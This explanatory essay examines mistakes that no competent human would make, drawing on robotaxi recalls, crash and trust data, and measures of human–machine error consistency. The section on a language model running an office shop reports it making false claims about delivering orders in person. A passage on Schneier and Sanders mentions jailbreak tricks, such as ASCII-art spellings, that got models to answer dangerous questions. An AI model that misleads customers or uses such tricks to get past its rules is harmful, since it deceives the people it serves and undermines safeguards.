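# Mistakes no human would make, and trust in autonomous systems

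## What is a mistake that no human would make?

A non-humanlike mistake is an error by a machine that a competent person would almost never make. Driverless cars, image classifiers and chatbots all make such errors, as well as more familiar ones. Misjudging the gap when turning across traffic is a familiar error, since other drivers have done it or come close. It is much stranger for a driverless car to enter a lane that anyone can see is closed. Robotaxis run by the company Waymo did roughly this in 2026, when they drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

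A machine can make fewer mistakes than people do and still make some that baffle them. Whether those mistakes should count against it, and how much, depends on what qualifies as a mistake no human would make, which is hard to define.

### Where a machine fails, and how

A machine's mistake is non-humanlike if nearly every competent person would get the same case right. It is also non-humanlike if the machine gives a wrong answer that almost no one would give, even though people may get the case wrong too.

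*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) gives a clear example of a mistake that people rarely make. The researchers showed about a hundred people the profiles of 50 criminal defendants and asked whether each defendant would commit a new crime within two years. For defendant A, 89% of people predicted a new crime and were wrong. For defendant B, 94% predicted a new crime and were right. The researchers also constructed artificial advisers. One erred only on the cases where people were most likely to err, so it got A wrong and B right. Another erred only where people were most likely to succeed, so it got A right and B wrong. Only the second adviser's mistake is non-humanlike, because almost everyone predicted B correctly.

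A mistake can be one no human would make because the answer itself is odd. Many people would mistake a blurred photograph of a husky for a wolf. A classifier that calls it a teapot is just as wrong, and has failed on a picture that people also find hard, but no person would have given that answer. The defendant task cannot show this difference, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest looking for it in tasks such as estimating house prices, where people might guess too low and a machine too high.

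"No human" is an exaggeration, since six people in a hundred got defendant B wrong. The definition doesn't specify how rare a mistake must be among humans to qualify, and a survey of only a hundred people can't reliably distinguish a mistake that one person in a hundred makes from one that nobody makes.

Driving is especially hard to judge by success rates alone. Drivers almost always cross junctions safely, so even misjudging a gap in traffic would look strange by that measure. The mistake seems ordinary because tight gaps are harder than wide ones, and because drivers who fail often do so by misjudging speed and distance. When people almost always get a task right, "easy" has to mean easy compared with other cases of the same task.

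### Strangeness is separate from frequency, severity and blame

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay on what AI errors mean for security, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that AI errors differ from human ones in their weirdness, rather than in how often they occur or how much damage they do.

The artificial advisers show that at least the frequency of mistakes can be separated from their strangeness. In one version of the experiment, all of them were right 84% of the time and differed only in which 8 of the 50 cases they got wrong.

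Severity comes apart from strangeness too. The table crosses the two, with examples mostly adapted from Schneier and Sanders.

| | Harmless | Grave |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | A student slips in a calculus exercise | A surgeon operates on the wrong limb |
| **Strange** | A chatbot states that cabbages eat goats | A driverless car passes closure signs and enters a freeway work zone |

Surgeons have operated on the wrong limb often enough that hospital staff now mark the correct one beforehand. That mistake is terrible, but humans make it. The claim about cabbages is bizarre and hurts nobody. Luck can also move a mistake from one column to the other, because a work zone may be empty or full of people when a car enters it, but the mistake stays in the same row.

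How strange a mistake is does not show whether anyone is to blame for it. A drunk driver who hits a parked car has made an ordinary mistake and deserves blame. When a machine does something inexplicable, an engineer may have been careless, or the team may have tested everything it could think of.

### Which human?

Whether a mistake counts as one no human would make can depend on which human the machine is compared with. *Normality and the Turing Test*, a 2025 paper on what kind of human a machine should have to resemble, uses spelling as its example. It associates imperfect spelling with the average person and perfect spelling with the exceptional person, so a misspelt word looks human by the first standard and suggests a machine by the second. In one trial the paper recounts, a judge correctly identified the human partly because of the many spelling mistakes.

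Expertise has a similar effect. Suppose a program misreads an X-ray that most laypeople would also misread but no radiologist would. Whether that mistake is non-humanlike depends on whose job the program is doing. The same doubt applies to the defendant example, because the people who judged A and B were online survey respondents. Judges might find different cases hard, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say researchers should test professionals separately.

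A driver who is drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone might well drive past a closure sign. The robotaxi's mistake in the work zone looks fairly ordinary by comparison.

Such drivers belong in an estimate of total harm, because whether driverless cars would reduce deaths depends partly on the crashes these drivers cause. For deciding whether a mistake is strange, an attentive and competent person is the better comparison, because that is who others expect to find doing the job. Schneier and Sanders observe that people do sometimes make random, incomprehensible mistakes, but that this often points to a more serious problem, and that we tend not to leave such people in charge of decisions. A machine that behaves like a competent person who is drunk does not meet the standard people apply to each other.

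### A hard case: driving into floodwater

On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reports that the car detected the water, slowed down and kept going. The flood washed it into Salado Creek. The recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, 2026), describes the flooded section of the 40 mph road as "untraversable". Another Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in the same city earlier that month.

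People also drive into hazards they have noticed, as the car did. *The Flood-Related Behaviour of River Users in Australia* (Peden, Franklin and Leggat, 2018) reports a survey of adults at four Australian river sites, in which 35.7% of the 676 who answered the question said they had driven through floodwater at some time. The researchers also breathalysed everyone. The share was 57.1% among the 49 people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05% or more, and 34.0%, still a large share, among the rest. The breath test measured how much people had drunk at the river that day, not their state when they drove into the water.

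Drivers sometimes enter floodwater knowingly. In *Why take the risk?*, a study of the psychology of floodwater driving, 66.8% of participants said they would stop and assess the situation before deciding, and 21% of those intended to drive through. A human might therefore slow down, notice the water and continue.

Peden and colleagues did not define "floodwaters", however, so their figures count a respondent who once crossed a few centimetres of still water the same as one who drove into a torrent. The survey therefore cannot show what share of drivers would have entered the water that carried off the Waymo car. Some certainly enter water that is just as dangerous, since people who drown in floods, both in Australia and internationally, were most often driving through floodwater beforehand. People also have reasons to do so that don't apply to an empty taxi. Peden and colleagues cite earlier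 research on tired drivers who face a long detour.

On balance, the San Antonio mistake looks more ordinary than strange. People do make this kind of error, although it is unknown whether that particular stretch of water would have been an easy case for them. Whether the mistake seems human depends largely on how it is described. "Drove into floodwater" fits a large minority of the Australians in the survey, while "drove an empty car into an impassable torrent with no reason to hurry" might fit almost nobody. Anyone who calls a mistake non-humanlike has to say how specifically they are describing it.

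### Kahneman's "modern Turing test"

The idea that a machine's mistakes should resemble ours goes back to Alan Turing. In the test he proposed in 1950, a judge converses with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, points out that the machine may make mistakes so long as humans would make them too. It may even need to make some on purpose, because a judge could identify a chess program by its superhuman play.

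The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won a Nobel prize for work on human judgment, suggested a different version in 2021. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' summary, a system may make mistakes that a human might make, but it has to avoid mistakes that people would find absurd. They cite *A Conversation on Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), an interview with Kahneman at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. According to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2021 invited talks round-up* (2022), when asked what a modern Turing test would look like, he replied that it might be a system that avoids absurd mistakes. He also wondered whether there was a finite list of types of absurd mistake that researchers could work through.

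The "test" is a tentative suggestion made in conversation, with no scoring rule or threshold. It has one clear advantage over Turing's version, which is that it restricts only a machine's failures, so a system can pass no matter how superhuman its abilities are.

Kahneman's wording also differs from the definition used here. He described how a mistake strikes people ("funny or absurd"), whereas the definition concerns what people would do. The two usually go together, but not always. Wrongly predicting that defendant B would stay out of trouble is not funny, even though 94% of people avoided that mistake. People do walk into glass doors, even though it looks funny. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say only that errors on easy cases *may* strike people as absurd.

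A more practical objection to wanting humanlike errors is that a machine that fails where people fail cannot help them there. Suppose a person and a machine each get 80 cases out of 100 right. If they fail on the same 20, the person gets 80 right whether or not they follow the machine's advice. If they fail on different cases, a person who takes only the good advice gets 100 right, and one who takes only the bad advice gets 60. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues make this argument in general terms (the numbers here are invented). Strange errors are therefore useful when a competent person is checking the output, but an empty robotaxi has no such person in it.

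Kahneman had already connected absurd errors with public acceptance. In a May 2021 interview with the Observer, reprinted as Adams (2021), in *Daniel Kahneman*, he said that a mistake by artificial intelligence "looks completely foolish to humans, or almost evil". Asked about driverless cars, he said that being a lot safer than people would not be enough. He offered no data for either remark in the interview, but together they cover most of the dispute about strange mistakes and trust.

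### Schneier and Sanders on the pattern of errors

Kahneman's suggestion applies to individual mistakes, but Schneier and Sanders are more interested in the pattern. They argue that human errors come at the edges of what a person knows and that they cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. People also make more errors when they are tired or distracted, and they often say so when they are out of their depth. According to the essay, the errors of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, don't follow this pattern. They are scattered across subjects, and a model's wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones.

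This matters because the usual safeguards are designed for the way humans make mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people slip when they do one task for too long, but rotation doesn't help with a machine that never tires. Other safeguards, such as asking the same question repeatedly in slightly different words and combining the answers, suit machines better than people. Schneier and Sanders also suggest training models to make more humanlike mistakes by penalising unintelligible errors more heavily.

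They say that some of the odd behavior of these systems resembles human behavior. Small changes in a question can swing a model's answer, as pollsters find they do with people. Some tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as saying the request is only a joke, would also work on a person. Others would not, such as spelling out words as pictures made of typed characters, which one group of researchers used to get models to answer dangerous questions.

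The essay argues persuasively that a pattern of errors matters, but its evidence that the pattern exists is weaker, because it gives examples but no counts. Its claim that a model might be equally likely to fail at calculus and to propose that cabbages eat goats is an illustration, and it refers to the models of early 2025. Researchers can measure whether machine errors really are scattered.

### Trust and reliance

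People may be less willing to depend on a machine if they cannot guess where it will fail next. Trust here means being willing to depend on a system because one expects it to perform well. Reliance means actually depending on it, by riding in the car, paying for the service or following the advice.

Whether people use a system depends on more than whether they trust it. Someone who distrusts robotaxis may still take one home because there is no bus. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people rated the advisers with humanlike errors as more accurate and more useful, though all the advisers they compared were equally accurate. The advisers with strange errors still changed more of their decisions overall, because they disagreed with people more often.

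## Which strange mistakes have autonomous systems made in public?

Most of the strange driving mistakes on the American public record are Waymo's, probably because Waymo does most of the driverless driving. In a paper on automated vehicles, the California State Assembly says Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles since 2023 and is the only company with a permit to deploy driverless cars in the state. Companies have to file a public report when they recall software over a safety defect, so the best-documented mistakes tend to be those that led to recalls.

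### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists thirteen cases from the following spring in which Waymo cars drove into roadworks. Six happened in Phoenix on April 11 and 19, when cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, when cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. One passenger, Elliot Slade, recalled in The Washington Times (2026) that "the Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge."

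Waymo said in its filing that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Almost any driver would see a row of cones, so few people would make the first mistake. But a startled person might make the second, seeing the cones and still making the bad choice to drive between them to get away from something else.

The company took its cars off freeways and began installing new software on June 16. It designed the update to recognise construction zones better, to rank them above other freeway hazards, and to slow the car whenever it might be in one. Freeway rides resumed on June 25.

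In another incident, on November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the next day another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to keep traffic behind it, usually to clear space for a crew or a crash scene ahead. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to slow it down. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked that too.

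Waymo changed its software that same day, November 6, to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the federal recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On November 9, three more cars drove into freeway lanes closed off with cones.

Two days later the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order restricted the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The department said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with construction workers and equipment, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). It wants evidence that the cars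 can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them back.

The ban became public on November 17. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other cities where it offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It still offered rides on ordinary streets and kept testing on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel. On November 19 it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. It had no permanent remedy yet, and the cars are staying off freeways for now.

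| Dates in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Passed ramp-closure signs into work zones, six times | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learn of and respond to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes | Paused freeway rides, then installed new software in June |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents | Changed the software on November 6 |
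| November 9 | Three cars entered coned-off lanes | Stopped freeway rides nationwide and filed a recall |

More incidents followed every fix except the last, which took the cars off freeways. The DMV also complained that the cars entered the Burlingame closure "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

The fixes may still have done some good. Recognising signs at a ramp is a different task from recognising cones beside a lane, so the spring changes may have solved one problem and left the other. The number of incidents also depends on how many closures the cars met, and neither the company nor the DMV has given that number. If the cars handled thousands of closures correctly in October, eight failures would be a low rate. But Waymo had told the federal regulator in July that new software was its remedy, and by November the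 cars were still entering closed lanes.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The DMV therefore based its finding of an imminent hazard on what could have happened to people working in those lanes.

Driving into a coned-off lane is clearly a non-humanlike mistake, at least compared with how a sober, attentive driver behaves. Seven cars from one fleet did it on the same day, which suggests a shared flaw rather than seven lapses of attention.

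The traffic break is an even clearer example. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes encountering one for the first time after moving to California. He didn't know what it was, but he saw a police car swerving with its lights on, so he slowed down and stayed behind it. This is only one driver's memory, but he also says he has seen a single trooper hold back six lanes this way. That could hardly work unless nearly every driver complied, including those who had never seen a traffic break before.

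### Other mistakes almost no driver would make

The worst outcome in this group involved a car from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The car braked but also hit her, as a human driver might have. It then did something much stranger and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it while trying to pull over out of traffic. According to Cruise's recall report, the software had classified the crash as a side impact, which would have made pulling over a sensible response.

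Some human drivers drag people, usually because they are fleeing. A driver who wanted to help and had just seen someone land in front of the car would not drive on. The pedestrian was seriously injured, and Cruise lost its permits to deploy cars and to test them without a human operator. The strangeness of the mistake doesn't fully explain the loss of the permits, because the DMV also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information about its cars.

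Waymo's second recall of November 2026 involved a smaller failure of the same kind. A Waymo car was following a police officer's hand signals at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car then failed to stay stopped, and there was a collision. Human drivers often lose sight of a traffic officer, such as when a bus passes, and they generally assume the officer is still there and the last signal still holds. Waymo finished updating its software to address the problem on November 6, before it filed the recall.

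This is probably a non-humanlike mistake, though less clearly than the traffic break. The public account omits how long the officer was out of view and what else was moving through the intersection. A person who had waited ten seconds with no officer in sight might have started creeping forward too.

### A language model in charge of a shop

Software agents also make strange mistakes, often with stakes low enough to be funny. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages.

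An AI model was running a shop when a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for about $15. The model replied that it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions. It had correctly identified the request and the offer, but almost any shopkeeper would have taken the money. Another time, it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that it had no body, it tried to contact the company's security team.

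Both mistakes are clearly unlike human ones, but the second is odd because a person could make exactly the same promise and keep it. No human would make that mistake because no human is in a position to be wrong about the promise.

Other failures in the shop were ordinary. Staff talked the model into handing out discount codes, and it sold some items for less than they cost. A new shopkeeper who wanted to be liked might do both. The shop lost money, and these mistakes probably cost it more than the blazer incident did. The episode is a good illustration of strange mistakes, but the model dates from early 2025, so the episode is poor evidence about what current agents get wrong.

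### Cases that look more human

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software release in August 2025. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had built in a feature to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. A car would stop for a school bus, calculate that it might be in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the path while the lights were still flashing.

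In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past the bus's extended arm. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behavior between late September and mid-November, but no collisions.

NHTSA, the federal regulator, first became involved when it opened an investigation after a media report of a different incident, in which a Waymo car came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out.

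Waymo finished installing a software fix on November 17, 2025, to stop its taxis from illegally passing school buses. School officials in Austin counted at least five more violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a complaint about a car that moved off while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. A year later the regulator, NHTSA, opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents it identified took place after Waymo said the work was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School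 Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Both statements can be true, because most of the later incidents could have happened between November and March, and police don't cite every violation.

The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, which surveys bus drivers, estimates that people pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times in a school year. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before it decided on a recall, and the company says its cars now do better than people. The reason Waymo's cars passed buses is peculiar, because human drivers who do so have usually failed to notice the bus or don't want to wait, and few would stop for it and then drive past as a courtesy to the bus.

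Whether this mistake counts as non-humanlike depends on whether its description includes the reason the car made it. There is a case for leaving the reason out, because a child in the road is in the same danger whatever the reason. But the reason matters a lot to an engineer, or to anyone trying to guess what the car will do next.

Driving onto the flooded road in San Antonio raises a similar doubt, as the previous section described that mistake as more ordinary than strange. According to NHTSA, Waymo's interim solution was to use weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood, which resembles what it later did about freeways. A person who drives into one flood may well learn to recognise the next, but Waymo's cars relied on avoiding such roads, at least until the company had finished a permanent fix.

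The San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025 is the most doubtful case. Much of the city lost its traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires of drivers, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that a queue built up and cars waited in the road for an answer. The company suspended its service that evening.

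Human drivers also hesitate and get in each other's way when traffic lights fail, but a person would eventually edge across rather than sit in the road waiting for permission from an office. Each car's caution was reasonable enough. The failure was strange because hundreds of human drivers would never all depend on the same small group of people to tell them whether to move.

### Crash rates

Despite mistakes like these, Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. These figures cover only miles driven with nobody at the wheel.

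These are Waymo's own calculations. An earlier version, published in a scientific journal, shows the method. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team of Waymo researchers, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The serious-injury figure is the least certain because Waymo's cars had only a handful of such crashes. Other researchers can partly check the work, because companies have to report driverless crashes to the federal regulator, which publishes them.

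The human baseline in that paper covers ordinary streets, where Waymo's passengers were riding at the time. The closed-lane incidents happened on freeways, so the baseline doesn't apply to them.

A bigger limitation is that most of the strange mistakes described above never enter the crash statistics. The closed-lane incidents of October and November, the car that tried to pass the police and the 12 cited school-bus violations involved no collision. A fleet could drive into coned-off lanes every week and keep an excellent crash rate as long as it was lucky or good at avoiding obstacles. Hogan suspects that Waymo's cars are good at this, and wouldn't have expected much harm from the traffic break. That may be right, but the cars could well be better than people at avoiding whatever is in a closed lane and worse at knowing to stay out of it.

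Some crashes that do enter the statistics aren't strange. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records an investigation into a Waymo car that struck and injured a child near a school in January 2026. Waymo says the child came out from behind a stopped vehicle and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. Careful human drivers have had accidents like this too. By contrast, nobody was hurt in the incidents that got Waymo banned from California's freeways.

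The crash figures are consistent with the list of strange mistakes. They are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets, but they don't measure how often the cars do something baffling that happens to end well.

### Surveys and ridership after incidents

Incidents like these may make people less willing to ride. The motoring organisation AAA has asked American drivers about this for years. In late 2017, 63% said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. An Uber test car then killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In spring 2018, 73% said they would be too afraid.

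That may well be a drop in trust after an accident, but a driver using Tesla's driver-assistance system also died in a crash that month, so the survey can't separate the effects of the two events. It also can't show whether people were reacting to the pedestrian's death, the software's failure to classify the pedestrian, or the news that the person supposed to be supervising the car had been looking at a phone.

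Later surveys make the link between incidents and fear look weaker. The share of people who told AAA they were afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, a bigger jump than in 2018, though no single accident coincided with it. It was 66% in early 2024, a few months after the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and California suspended the company's permits. The survey showed no national rise in fear after that strange and serious mistake. But most of the people AAA surveys have never been near a robotaxi, and answers in San Francisco might have changed a lot.

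Waymo's ridership, which measures reliance rather than trust, rose from about 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 to more than 400,000 by February 2026. The school-bus citations and the power cut both happened during that period. But Waymo was also adding cars and opening new areas, so rides could have grown even if the incidents put some customers off. A better test would follow the same riders in one city before and after an incident, and compare them with riders in a city where people had barely heard of it.

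The freeway ban won't provide that test, because Waymo withdrew its freeway rides within days of the November incidents. Any fall in freeway trips after that reflects the withdrawal, regardless of what passengers would have chosen. None of these figures isolates the effect of an incident on trust, or how much of that effect comes from the incident's strangeness.

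## How can one measure whether a machine errs like a person?

Accuracy is the usual way to compare a machine with a person, but it measures only how often each is wrong. A person and a machine can be equally accurate and still fail on different cases, as the artificial advisers in the defendant experiment did.

Researchers look beyond accuracy by comparing which cases people and the machine get wrong, sorting the machine's mistakes by kind, or checking whether it fails more often on tasks that people find harder.

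### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, which measures how far two decision-makers fail on the same cases. The calculation starts with the observed agreement, meaning the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate decision-makers will agree on most cases simply because both are usually right, so the next step is to work out how often they would agree by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂:

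expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The first term is the probability that both are right, and the second is the probability that both are wrong. The final score, kappa, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that the machine and the person fail on exactly the same cases. A kappa of 0 means that their errors overlap only as much as expected by chance, and a negative kappa means that they tend to fail on different cases.

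Suppose a person and a machine are each 90% accurate over 100 pictures. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If their errors never overlap, the machine fails on ten pictures, the person fails on another ten, and they agree on the remaining 80. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. It rises quickly once they start to share errors:

| Pictures both get wrong | Observed agreement | Kappa |
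|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

The lowest score is only slightly negative because chance alone would have produced just one shared error.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive meaning. When two decision-makers are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of results one would have to copy from the other. For example, kappa would be 0.44 if the machine copied the person's result, right or wrong, on 44% of the pictures and worked independently on the rest.

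In the original study, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. One set of 1,280 pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people, but 0.068, barely above chance, between people and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time. ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network that its designers had modelled on the brain's visual system, but the errors of CORnet-S were not much like people's either. More accurate classifiers were no closer to people on these pictures. AlexNet, from 2012, was slightly closer than ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, at 0.080.

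Those classifiers date from 2020, and the gap has narrowed since. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader benchmark of 17 experiments with distorted or stylised pictures, on which the average kappa between people is 0.43. A large recent model, OpenCLIP, scored 0.28. When the researchers blurred the pictures before the model classified them, its score rose to 0.37. With a filter tuned for the purpose, it reached 0.38, but the researchers tuned and scored the filter on the same pictures.

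The proposed explanation is the limits of human eyesight. In a fifth of a second people take in little fine detail, while the model receives every pixel. Much of the apparent strangeness of the model's errors therefore arose because it saw more detail than people did. Blurring the images reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, which is also the human average, so blurring a robotaxi's cameras would be a bad way to make its mistakes more familiar.

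In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results. They grouped distorted pictures by how much harder the distortion made them for people, and dropped those so degraded that people were only guessing. They conclude that, on the rest, no model agrees with people nearly as much as people agree with each other. Models trained on both pictures and text came closest overall. Older convolutional networks, the type Geirhos and colleagues tested, did fairly well on mild distortions, but their error consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur or noise.

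The two results are compatible, because Xu and colleagues tested models without the extra blurring step. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark of distorted pictures, also found that kappa between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. The best current models err a good deal more like people than the best models of 2020 did, but people still err more like each other than like these models.

Comparisons between individual models are much less reliable. Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 pictures, the uncertainty around a kappa can span about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines reported in earlier work. They advise using at least 1,000 pictures. When they reanalysed the older data, the gap between people and machines held up, but many of the differences between models did not.

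Kappa also works badly when one side is much more accurate than the other. Suppose a person gets 75 pictures out of 100 right and a machine gets 99. If the machine's single error is on a picture that the person also got wrong, kappa is about 0.06. If it is on a picture that the person got right, kappa is about −0.02. These scores are almost the same, even though the machine's only mistake is humanlike in the first case and strange in the second. This is a serious drawback because people most want to use this kind of test on machines that fail less often than people do.

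### The same wrong answer

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answer was given. If a person calls a blurred husky a wolf and a classifier calls it a teapot, kappa counts this as agreement because both are wrong. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure called misclassification agreement, which measures how often the two give the same wrong answer in the cases both get wrong.

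Xu and colleagues applied both measures to their distorted pictures. When the distortion was mild, several models matched people's wrong answers nearly as often as people matched each other's. Some distortions seem to lead people and machines to the same wrong answer. But when the researchers reduced the pictures' contrast, people agreed closely on which ones were difficult and very little on what they showed. An odd answer from a machine on a low-contrast picture is weak evidence that it errs unlike a person, because people's wrong answers vary widely too. Any such measure needs agreement between people as a baseline.

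Mistakes can also be lopsided. A system might often mistake cats for dogs but rarely dogs for cats. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) examined this asymmetry in people and neural networks, using distorted pictures from 16 categories. People's mistakes were lopsided on 71% of pairs of categories, but the two directions differed by only about 4 percentage points on average. The networks' mistakes were lopsided on 54% of pairs, by an average of 14 points. The networks tended to give the same few wrong answers for many different things.

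Extra training on distorted pictures reduced the networks' overall lopsidedness to about the human level, but their confusions were still spread across fewer pairs than people's. A single total can therefore make a machine look humanlike when its pattern of errors is different. But users might learn to watch for one frequent wrong answer more easily than for many slight tendencies, so a less humanlike machine isn't necessarily less predictable.

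### Sorting the mistakes by kind

When a classifier is nearly always right, it is practical to review every mistake it makes. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) did this in *When does dough become a bagel?* with ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. A panel of five researchers reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large model, ViT-3B, had made on about 20,000 images.

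The panel set aside 298 apparent mistakes because the model's answer was correct or debatable, or because the official label was wrong. In one picture, the model had identified a yellow car as a taxi, though nothing but its color marked it as one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up the taxis there, and found that the model's strange-looking answer was right.

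That left 378 real mistakes. The panel sorted them into four kinds, and Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, later sorted the same mistakes with software:

| Kind of mistake | Example | Panel's count | Software's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar things | A French horn labelled a cornet | 242 | 224 |
| Giving the nearest label to something not on the list | A chinchilla labelled a hamster | 54 | 49 |
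| Naming something absent that often goes with the scene | "Desktop computer" for a desk with a mouse and monitor | 52 | 31 |
| Failing on an untypical example | An unusual whistle labelled "perfume" | 30 | 12 |
| Unexplained | | 0 | 62 |

Most of these mistakes look fairly human. Many people would confuse a French horn with a cornet, or one breed of dog with another.

The panel also graded each mistake as major or minor. A mistake was major if a person who understood the labels would find it obviously wrong, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. About 41% of the mistakes (155) were major. Yet on a sample of 1,000 images that people had also labelled, the model was right 97.8% of the time and the best human labeller 97.4%.

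This comes close to counting non-humanlike mistakes, but recognizing that an answer is obviously wrong is easier than producing the right one. A person who would never accept "jigsaw puzzle" once someone pointed to the dough might still have chosen it when picking in a hurry from 1,000 labels. The panel also didn't grade the best human's mistakes in the same way, and some of those might have looked just as silly.

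It is not entirely clear whether serious mistakes make up a smaller share of a better model's errors. Vasudevan and colleagues found that major mistakes made up 41% of ViT-3B's errors and 36% of a more accurate model's, a difference small enough to be chance. Peychev and colleagues had far more data, because their software could sort the mistakes of 962 models. They found that the share of unexplained failures fell steadily as accuracy rose, and fell faster among the most accurate models.

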